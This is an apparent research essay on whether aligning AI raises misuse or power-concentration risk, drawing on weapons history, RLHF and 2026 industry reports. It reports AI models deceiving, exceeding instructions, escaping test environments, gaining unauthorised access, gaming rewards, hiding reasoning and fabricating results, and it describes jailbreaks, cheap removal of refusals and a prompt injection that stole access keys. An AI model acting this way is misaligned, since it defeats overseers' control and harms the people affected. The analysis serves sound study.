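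Locks on nuclear weapons help control who can authorise their use. In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

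A lock of this kind makes unauthorised use harder and leaves authorised use almost as easy, which is why it seems an attractive model for AI safety. No unauthorised nuclear explosion had happened before the locks were introduced, so nobody can show how many they prevented. They may have caused some risk compensation by making it more acceptable to keep warheads abroad. The United States had about 7,000 warheads in Europe by the late 1960s, more than when Kennedy ordered the locks, though rivalry with the Soviet Union could explain the increase on its own.

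Armed forces also worry that a lock will fail to open when they need the weapon. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people the lock was supposed to constrain had in effect disabled it. Even a working lock, which can stop a rogue officer, does not constrain a president who legitimately holds the code.

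### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant by changing their speed. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It copied itself onto about 100,000 computers, but its destructive part ran only if it found the arrangement of industrial equipment used at Natanz. Its designers also set it to stop spreading in June 2012. It probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges and did little harm elsewhere.

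NotPetya had no such limits. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread across connected machines and scrambled their data beyond recovery. Within hours it had crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and hit Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

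NotPetya, the uncontrolled weapon, did far more harm, and the lack of control did not stop Russia from releasing it. Russia may not have foreseen how far it would spread, or may not have cared. Some analysts think Russia wanted to punish any foreign company that did business in Ukraine. If so, some of the spread that looked like a loss of control was deliberate.

Stuxnet's precision also did not lead to a wave of similar attacks. That precision took years of work and detailed knowledge of one plant, which made the attack hard to repeat. If AI made such tailoring easy, precise sabotage might become common, but the AI's skill would contribute at least as much as its alignment.

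### Reading the cases together

How well a state can control a weapon's effects is a poor guide to how often it will use the weapon. The record fits better with how well the state can limit the consequences for itself, such as retaliation. States used gas against enemies who could not answer with gas, sent drones where nobody was likely to shoot them down, and carried out covert cyberattacks. They did not use nuclear weapons when the enemy or its ally could strike back. The British gas attack at Loos does not fit this pattern, and neither do the many wars in which a state could have used gas safely and did not.

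If AI is similar, alignment would increase misuse mainly where operators hold back because they fear the AI itself. A government that holds back because it fears retaliation would still have that reason, unless AI also helped it avoid retaliation or win before anyone could respond.

None of these cases shows that better control over a weapon's effects raised the total harm to bystanders. The strikes in Pakistan come closest, but that result depends on how one counts a single attack. The cases support the middle claim, that alignment increases some other risk, more than the strong claim, that it raises total risk.

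These weapons may not be a representative sample, because they are famous mostly for having been built at great expense or used to terrible effect. A weapon that people abandoned early because they could not control it leaves little trace. In the early 1960s, the United States worked on Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could have spread radioactive exhaust over allied countries on its way to the target. The government cancelled it in 1964, partly because of this risk and partly because ballistic missiles did the job better. Leaving out such projects makes poor control look like less of a brake on deployment than it was. Leaving out ordinary successes, such as guided anti-tank missiles, hides cases in which a weapon became reliable and armies around the world bought it. A writer can also reach almost any conclusion by choosing either drones or small nuclear weapons as the example.

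The comparison with AI is limited because gas that drifts back over a trench has no aims, whereas a misaligned AI might have aims and hide them until its operators depended on it. War elephants are a closer match because they had fears of their own and could turn and trample the army that had brought them. The Roman historian Livy describes Carthaginian drivers who carried a mallet and chisel to kill any elephant that ran wild among their own troops. Armies went on using elephants for centuries with this crude means of stopping them.

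Unlike a bomb, gas shell or computer worm, an AI could also refuse an order because of its content. A permissive action link would unlock a nuclear weapon for a president who had decided on a massacre, but an AI with misuse resistance could recognise the massacre and refuse to help, as some soldiers have done, unless someone had first retrained it to obey. The nearest historical evidence on whether such refusals work comes from soldiers and officials who received criminal orders, and from what their superiors did to replace them.

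## Does unreliability hold back AI deployment?

If fear of unreliable AI restrains the companies that build it, we would expect them to hold back models that misbehave and to deploy faster once a method makes models behave better. The usual historical example is the method used to train ChatGPT.

### From alignment research to ChatGPT

A newly trained language model only continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such a model into an assistant. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate those answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Finally, the language model answers many more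 requests while an algorithm adjusts it towards answers that score highly.

If one answer scores *a* and another scores *b*, the reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers the first as 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *a*)). A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. The formula is the same whatever the raters like, so a company could use it to reward honesty, flattery or loyalty to a political party.

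Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as alignment research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that when he joined OpenAI in 2017, most researchers he had talked to thought training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical. He considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. Christiano wanted to get the simple method working so that researchers could move on to its deeper flaws, such as its reliance on people to judge actions whose consequences they cannot easily evaluate. A team under Geoffrey Irving completed a first version for language models in 2019, and other colleagues later turned the method into a product.

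That product was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, though it did not know more. Improving a product this way was much cheaper for a company than building a model 100 times larger.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a news report in the comments on Christiano's post.

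### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Christiano thinks RLHF research sped up powerful AI only slightly. His "wild guess" is that all his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including some on early language models, brought it forward by a few days. He argues that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that other people would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He also expects that faster investment would make up part of any delay, as people who had underestimated AI for longer noticed their mistake. He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones.

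Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and he credited at least half of its impact to RLHF. He doubted that RLHF was inevitable, since the only other company that had built a similar training system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

Their disagreement narrowed once they compared numbers. Christiano pointed out that $10 billion was only 2–5% of what Habryka took to be total AI investment, and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI.

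Suppose powerful AI brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Having it 16 weeks longer would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk, and one week longer would add 0.02. Both are far smaller than the rise from 10% to 28% required for the strong claim to hold in the earlier example. But several such advances would add up, and Habryka worried less about the lost weeks than about Microsoft and Google joining the race.

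A more direct comparison is between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF and came out just before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not realised how good language models had become.

A modest average improvement can come with a large reduction in the worst behaviour. Habryka's example was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the writer Gwern Branwen guessed had not been trained with RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, its hostile outbursts showed that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable. One commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another suggested that RLHF does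 more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and that companies decide what to release largely based on the bad ones.

If unreliability holds back deployment, RLHF made companies more willing to release AI. But Microsoft released Sydney despite its unreliability, and OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020. The ChatGPT case is therefore better evidence that alignment research makes AI more attractive to customers than that companies had been keeping AI off the market for fear it was unreliable.

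One critic argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing the work earlier left more time for harder alignment problems, and that any harm has to be weighed against that benefit. Nielsen, who thinks much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, has to make the same comparison.

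Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, leaves much of the rating of a model's responses to another AI. Its inventors warned, with reason, that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. With RLHF, someone who wants a model that writes threats to journalists must pay people to read and approve thousands of them, and some of those people may refuse or talk to the press. With constitutional AI, a page of principles could replace most of those people. The warning is about making harmful systems easier to train, so it would hold even if no company had ever delayed a product for fear that it was unreliable.

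### What companies held back in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model misbehaved. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI found that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. Lü (2026) explains in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the model did not always report its own actions accurately and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services without permission.

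These are alignment failures, so a better-aligned GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have reached customers on time. But the delay was short. OpenAI released the next version on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the pause followed the company's disclosure that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

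Anthropic also slowed some of its work. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. In February it had undone three days of one model's training after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks.

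Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features for a time. Fear of misaligned AI was only part of the reason for this large sacrifice. Anthropic also worried that skilled attackers would try to steal its models, and an obedient model is at least as attractive to a thief as a disobedient one.

In October, Anthropic reported milder misbehaviour. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This restricts Anthropic's tests, not its products, and may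 leave the company knowing less about how Claude behaves on the open internet, where customers use it.

The restraint could become much stronger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. In internal tests, the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. But some employees also fear that executives, who make the decisions, will put profit before safety.

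### Fear of the model and fear of its users

Some models would stay restricted even if they were perfectly obedient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes two separate developments that had raised the company's concern. One was that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Better alignment would help prevent another such break-in, but it would not reduce Astra's hacking ability, and an obedient Astra would be more useful to hackers.

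When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it made the model refuse advanced hacking tasks, such as writing code to show that attackers could exploit a software flaw, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

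| Restriction | Main fear | Would a more obedient model remove the reason for it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | The model deceives people and exceeds its instructions | Yes |
| Anthropic cuts live web access in internal tests | The model takes unauthorised actions | Yes |
| OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse advanced hacking tasks | Users attack computer systems | No |
| Companies add biological safeguards in 2025 | Users make weapons | No |

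Only the first two rows are evidence that unreliability holds back deployment. A company might loosen the restrictions in the other rows if its models got better at resisting misuse by refusing harmful requests. Alignment to the developer could help with that, but alignment to the user would not.

### What they deployed anyway

OpenAI did not wait for proof that GPT-6 Astra was reliable before releasing it. The model reached customers within weeks of the company's August warning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model had needed extra time to meet safety and alignment standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, even though the company acknowledged that the model was better at hiding its reasoning. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),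 OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI relied partly on better behaviour and partly on monitoring to deploy GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also began to monitor all of the model's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. Monitoring can partly substitute for alignment, because a company that expects to catch most misbehaviour can sell a model it does not fully trust. If so, fear of unreliable AI delays deployment less than it otherwise would, and better alignment does less to speed it up.

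The halved rate of flags also shows how risk compensation could arise. If people trusted GPT-6 Astra enough to give it three times as many tasks as its predecessor, serious incidents would rise by half, even though each task was safer.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Earlier that month Anthropic had concluded that the misbehaviour in the summer's cybersecurity incidents was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. That is a reasonable ground for continuing to sell Claude. But it also means an alarming test result need not delay a release, and some of the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic reported in October came from its own internal use.

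Fear has limited internal use even less. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out alignment tests and close monitoring for models its staff use internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

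Unreliability has therefore held back AI releases more than companies' own use of their AI. This makes unreliability a poor safeguard against power concentration, because a company that keeps its strongest AI to itself gives its leaders a tool that nobody else has.

### Do customers wait for reliable AI?

By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues write that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. People adopted it even though the best systems still struggled to count objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, fewer than 10% of people probably used AI, but cost and poor internet access could explain this low use at least as well as distrust.

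Bengio and colleagues also warn that malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. This is compatible with the rapid growth, because a mistake costs far more in some jobs than in others. Suppose an AI saves a business $20 each time it does a task, but makes a serious mistake 2% of the time. If a mistake costs $100 to put right, the average loss is $2 per task, and the business gains by using the AI. If a mistake costs $5,000, the average loss is $100, and the business should wait until the error rate falls below 0.4%. (These figures are invented.)

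Greater reliability would hardly change the first business's decision but could reverse the second's. A general planning a coup is more like the second business, since one mistake could mean prison or death. The popularity of chatbots is therefore little evidence of whether unreliability deters plotters, though it suggests that companies can find hundreds of millions of customers without solving alignment first.

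### How fast would deployment have gone otherwise?

Nobody can directly measure how much unreliability slows deployment, because that would require knowing how quickly companies would have deployed equally capable models that behaved well. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on time, it might have released GPT-6.2 Astra earlier, later or not at all, so the gap between the planned and actual release dates is only a rough guide to the delay.

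OpenAI may also have had motives other than alignment. It confirmed the cancellation a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. A company that fears new laws or bad publicity may hold back a model it would otherwise consider safe enough to sell.

Public announcements can also overstate or understate how much unreliability holds back deployment. Companies have reason to publicise delays that make them look responsible, which exaggerates the effect. But announcements miss the uses that engineers never propose because everyone knows they would be unsafe, such as letting an AI run a power station.

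Even a surge in deployment after an alignment breakthrough would be hard to interpret, because companies tend to improve alignment and capability together. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as both its most intelligent and its most aligned system, so if customers give it more work than its predecessor, either improvement could be the reason. The two versions of text-davinci came closer to a fair comparison, but ChatGPT, which was free and simple to use, came out within days of the second, so it is hard to isolate the effect of RLHF on demand.

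The delays so far have mostly lasted weeks, so alignment research could not bring releases forward by much. That could change if the employees who spoke to Mills get their way and the companies keep their strongest models off the market for years. After an alignment breakthrough, the companies could then release several generations of AI at once, leaving governments and defenders little time to prepare for what people might do with them.

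## Recorded misuse of AI by criminals and state hackers

AI companies look for people who use their models to steal, spy or spread propaganda, and publish accounts of some cases they find. These accounts bear on two parts of the argument: whether an AI's mistakes hinder attackers, and how well training a model to refuse harmful requests protects everyone else.

### A spying campaign and its invented results

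In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

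Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. At one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving permission to continue.

But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considers these fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

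This is direct evidence that unreliability hinders attackers, but weaker evidence that alignment would have helped them, because Claude may have invented results through incompetence rather than misalignment. The attackers had also overcome Claude's training against harmful behaviour by lying about who they were and what the work was for. A model with better judgement might have invented fewer results but also been harder to fool.

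### Checking is cheap for a hacker

Suppose an AI reports 100 findings and 40 of them are false. A person who needs five minutes to check each one will spend more than eight hours on the list. Now suppose a second AI tests the findings first, and rejects nine in ten of the false ones and none of the true ones. That leaves 64 findings, of which only four are false. The error rate has dropped from 40% to about 6%, although the first AI is no more reliable than before. (The figures are invented.)

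Attackers have started to check their AI systems' findings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes one criminal whose AI agents' findings were retested before going into a report. A separate group told its agents to provide evidence for any flaw they claimed to have found, and a hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) used agents to vet the findings of several models.

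Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes similar efforts. Attackers appeared to be testing AI-written code on practice systems to make it more reliable, and some malware instructed an AI model not to make things up.

In the same report, Google describes finding criminals with a "zero-day" exploit, which is code that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It was the first such exploit Google had found in criminal hands that it believes AI helped to develop. The code's explanatory notes included an invented severity score for the flaw, which did not affect how the code ran but helped Google recognise the work of an AI.

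Hackers can cope with AI's errors because they usually find out quickly whether something works, and a failed attempt often does them little harm. A general planning a coup can't rehearse it and may get only one chance. Unreliability is therefore less of an obstacle to hacking than to a coup, and the hackers' success with error-prone AI is weak evidence about whether a would-be dictator would trust it.

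Weapons developers may be somewhere in between. Anthropic found a team in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. The team lost the rocket but could try again.

### Who uses AI, and what it adds

In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, attackers were mostly fitting AI into their existing ways of working. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, had tried to use it to make its work more efficient and free of errors. By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating the work in most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described. The cases in its report ranged from hacking to propaganda, fraud and surveillance:

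| Who used Claude | What for | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Attacking European political parties, media and think tanks | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| An advertising agency in France | Writing at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Most drew little visible interest |
| An app studio in China | Running fake people on dating apps | Talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks |
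| A consultant in Mali | Building a phone surveillance system for state intelligence | In use, and does not need Claude to run |

AI mostly gave hackers extra labour. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, but individuals could now do work that used to take a team. Townsend (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Google in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. However, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic investigated. Handing more of the work to AI made attacks cheaper and faster, but not necessarily more harmful.

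The number of zero-day flaws that attackers are known to have exploited each year did not surge as AI improved. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. This is a rough check on AI misuse, because the count ends before most of the cases in Anthropic's report began and leaves out attacks that rely on stolen passwords or known flaws.

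Propaganda campaigns are usually short of readers, and AI is less help in attracting them. As of May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen AI produce a breakthrough in influence campaigns. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate operation built around a supposed expert community in Israel. The operation seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

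OpenAI gave a higher impact rating to another Russian operation, which ran a front think tank in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. The think tank's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The campaign seems to have benefited more from deceiving real people than from generating text.

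The surveillance cases are more relevant to power concentration, because a shortage of staff often limits surveillance. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The consultant in Mali designed a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, and had the warrant requirement removed from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. A team of engineers might have objected to removing it, or told a journalist.

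These cases support the enabling effect, but they don't show how much of it came from alignment. Claude could write surveillance software partly because it had become a better programmer. It would have been much less useful if it had ignored instructions, but the customer would also have rejected it if it had followed them and written bad code.

### How often models refuse

Figures for refusals in real use are rare. Anthropic reported that Claude refused nine out of ten direct and obviously malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. The figure comes from one persistent user, so it is not a general refusal rate.

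Even a 90% refusal rate gives limited protection if someone can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts would give a 52% chance of at least one answer, and 22 would give a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a similar one. Repeated attempts may also alert the company.

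Claude also refused inconsistently in other cases. It refused to help a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them. The propagandist attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. In China, Claude at first refused to produce a report for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another Chinese case, it complied with requests over many sessions.

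On the dating apps, the individual conversations looked like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to seriously ill or distressed users, but carried on. Besides teaching a model to recognise harm, training must therefore make it refuse even when the operator's instructions say otherwise.

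Newer models do not always resist misuse better. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, and that they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes.

However, stronger safeguards can reduce misuse. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse that Anthropic found and described in its September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. If attackers cared only about reliability, they should have preferred these models. But Mythos was not publicly available, and Fable had been on sale for only part of the period. Attackers may also have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

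Some of this protection comes from outside the model. Companies use separate filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous exchanges, and they also close accounts. Such measures can stop a harmful request even when the model itself would have obeyed. In one case the filters kept a researcher who was planning risky experiments on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which could give only limited help. (Anthropic does not claim that this researcher, or the other scientists in its report, intended harm.)

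Determined users can also switch to a competitor's model. The developer of a platform for virologists arranged to use more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the developer returned within days. Improving one company's safeguards protects the public less if a competitor's similar model will do the same work.

### Keeping the skill and dropping the refusals

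A developer uses much the same training to teach a model to help and to refuse, rewarding good answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. But whoever controls the training can keep rewarding good answers and stop rewarding refusals, or penalize them.

In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. The retrained model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests and kept its general abilities. The work by Esvelt and colleagues that Nielsen cites was similarly cheap. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot close a user's account or recall downloaded copies.

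Safeguards that limit what a model knows are harder to undo. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed material about biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting model withstood a much larger amount of hostile retraining than models with safeguards added after training. But it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering training data also would not work for skills that honest work needs, such as programming.

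Closed models are vulnerable too, because a competitor can train its own model on their answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of conducting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using them to train its Qwen models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt to extract its models' private reasoning.

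Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to such copies. In its own research, a copied model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in making copying look dangerous. But its claim about safeguards is plausible, because a company that wants Claude's programming skill can leave Claude's refusals out of the training data.

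Training a model to refuse therefore protects best against outsiders who have no better model to use, and much less against governments, companies and skilled groups that can train their own. These groups are also the best placed to concentrate power.

### When the victim's own AI helps the thief

Better alignment can also deprive attackers of a tool, because an AI that follows the wrong person's instructions is a danger to its owner. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers (Fadilpašić, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*, 2026). The company's own investigation found that the thieves had used a fake job interview, a doctored developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026).

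The thieves may also have used their own AI. Before Binance published its findings, Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reported that security experts believed North Korean hackers used AI to research targets and manipulate people. A cybersecurity expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* said that Binance's own AI tools had become part of the hack. The theft suggests that attackers can turn a company's AI against it and, if the thieves also used their own AI, that AI makes attackers more capable.

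Whether better alignment would have stopped the thieves depends on how they took over Binance's tool. If they gave it orders through an employee's account, an obedient tool would have followed them unless they looked suspicious. If they hid orders in material it was reading, a tool that could distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's would have ignored those orders.

Anthropic describes an attack of the second kind, in which a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions that made an AI company's automated testing system hand over its access keys. The criminal then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Making AI systems resist such instructions would help their owners without helping the criminal. This benefit of alignment will grow as more companies let AI handle money and confidential data.

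### What company reports miss

An AI company can show that a certain kind of misuse has happened, and it can often see the attackers' requests in detail. Outsiders sometimes confirm part of its account. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described a method of attack through hotel wifi that Anthropic later traced to a Russian espionage group using Claude.

But companies can report only the misuse they detect, so more reports do not necessarily mean more misuse. If a company detects a fifth of 50 operations one year and half of 40 the next, the number of detected cases doubles from 10 to 20 even though misuse has fallen. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe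 it is remain limited.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer, where we expect the most careful attackers to work.

Commercial interests may affect what companies emphasize in their reports. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) reports that attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks, and also promotes a Google security product that uses AI to defend against them. The threat may be real, but Google gains if customers take it seriously.

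The biggest gap in these reports concerns the deployment brake, because the attackers they describe are mostly people whom unreliability did not put off. A company may never notice a criminal who tried an AI, received three invented passwords and went back to older methods, and it won't notice one who never tried because he expected the AI to fail. Researchers would need to know about attacks that nobody attempted to measure how many people unreliability does put off.

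## Whether defence keeps pace with attack

Criminals and spies use AI, and so do the people they attack. An AI that reliably does what its operators want can find software flaws for a hospital, spot a fraudulent transfer for a bank or help a laboratory design a vaccine. Defenders outnumber attackers and usually have more money. The research firm Gartner expected organisations to spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. Defenders can also work openly, and AI companies can give them the best models first.

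Reliability may even help defenders more than attackers. As an illustration, suppose a program has 20 flaws, any of which would let an intruder in, and an AI has a 50% chance of finding each one. An attacker who uses the AI is almost certain to find at least one flaw, while a defender who uses it will miss about ten. If the chance rises to 99%, the attacker gains almost nothing, but the defender misses only 0.2 flaws on average. Reliability is most useful to whoever needs everything to go right, which is usually the defender in hacking but the plotter in a 30-step coup.

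### Why attackers may gain first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance, the relative cost of attack and defence, changes when both sides invest more. Better AI has much the same effect as extra investment, because it lets each side search more software for vulnerabilities or field more drones.

In their model of hacking, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which on average number *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*. With 100 flaws, the results are:

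| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds half as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. Later the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and the attacker runs out of options. A defender with twice the attacker's resources halves the danger at each stage, but the danger still rises before it falls.

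Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender spreads its troops evenly across the points, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has one unit, the equivalent of 0.8 units gets through. This rises to 1.2 when each side has two units and falls to zero when each has five.

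The pattern depends on attackers having a limited number of ways to attack, and on the defender winning where both sides are at full strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defence probably does not. They also point out that automated tools might lead both sides to find the same software flaws, which would favour the defender. In the long run, they expect automation to favour defence decisively if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

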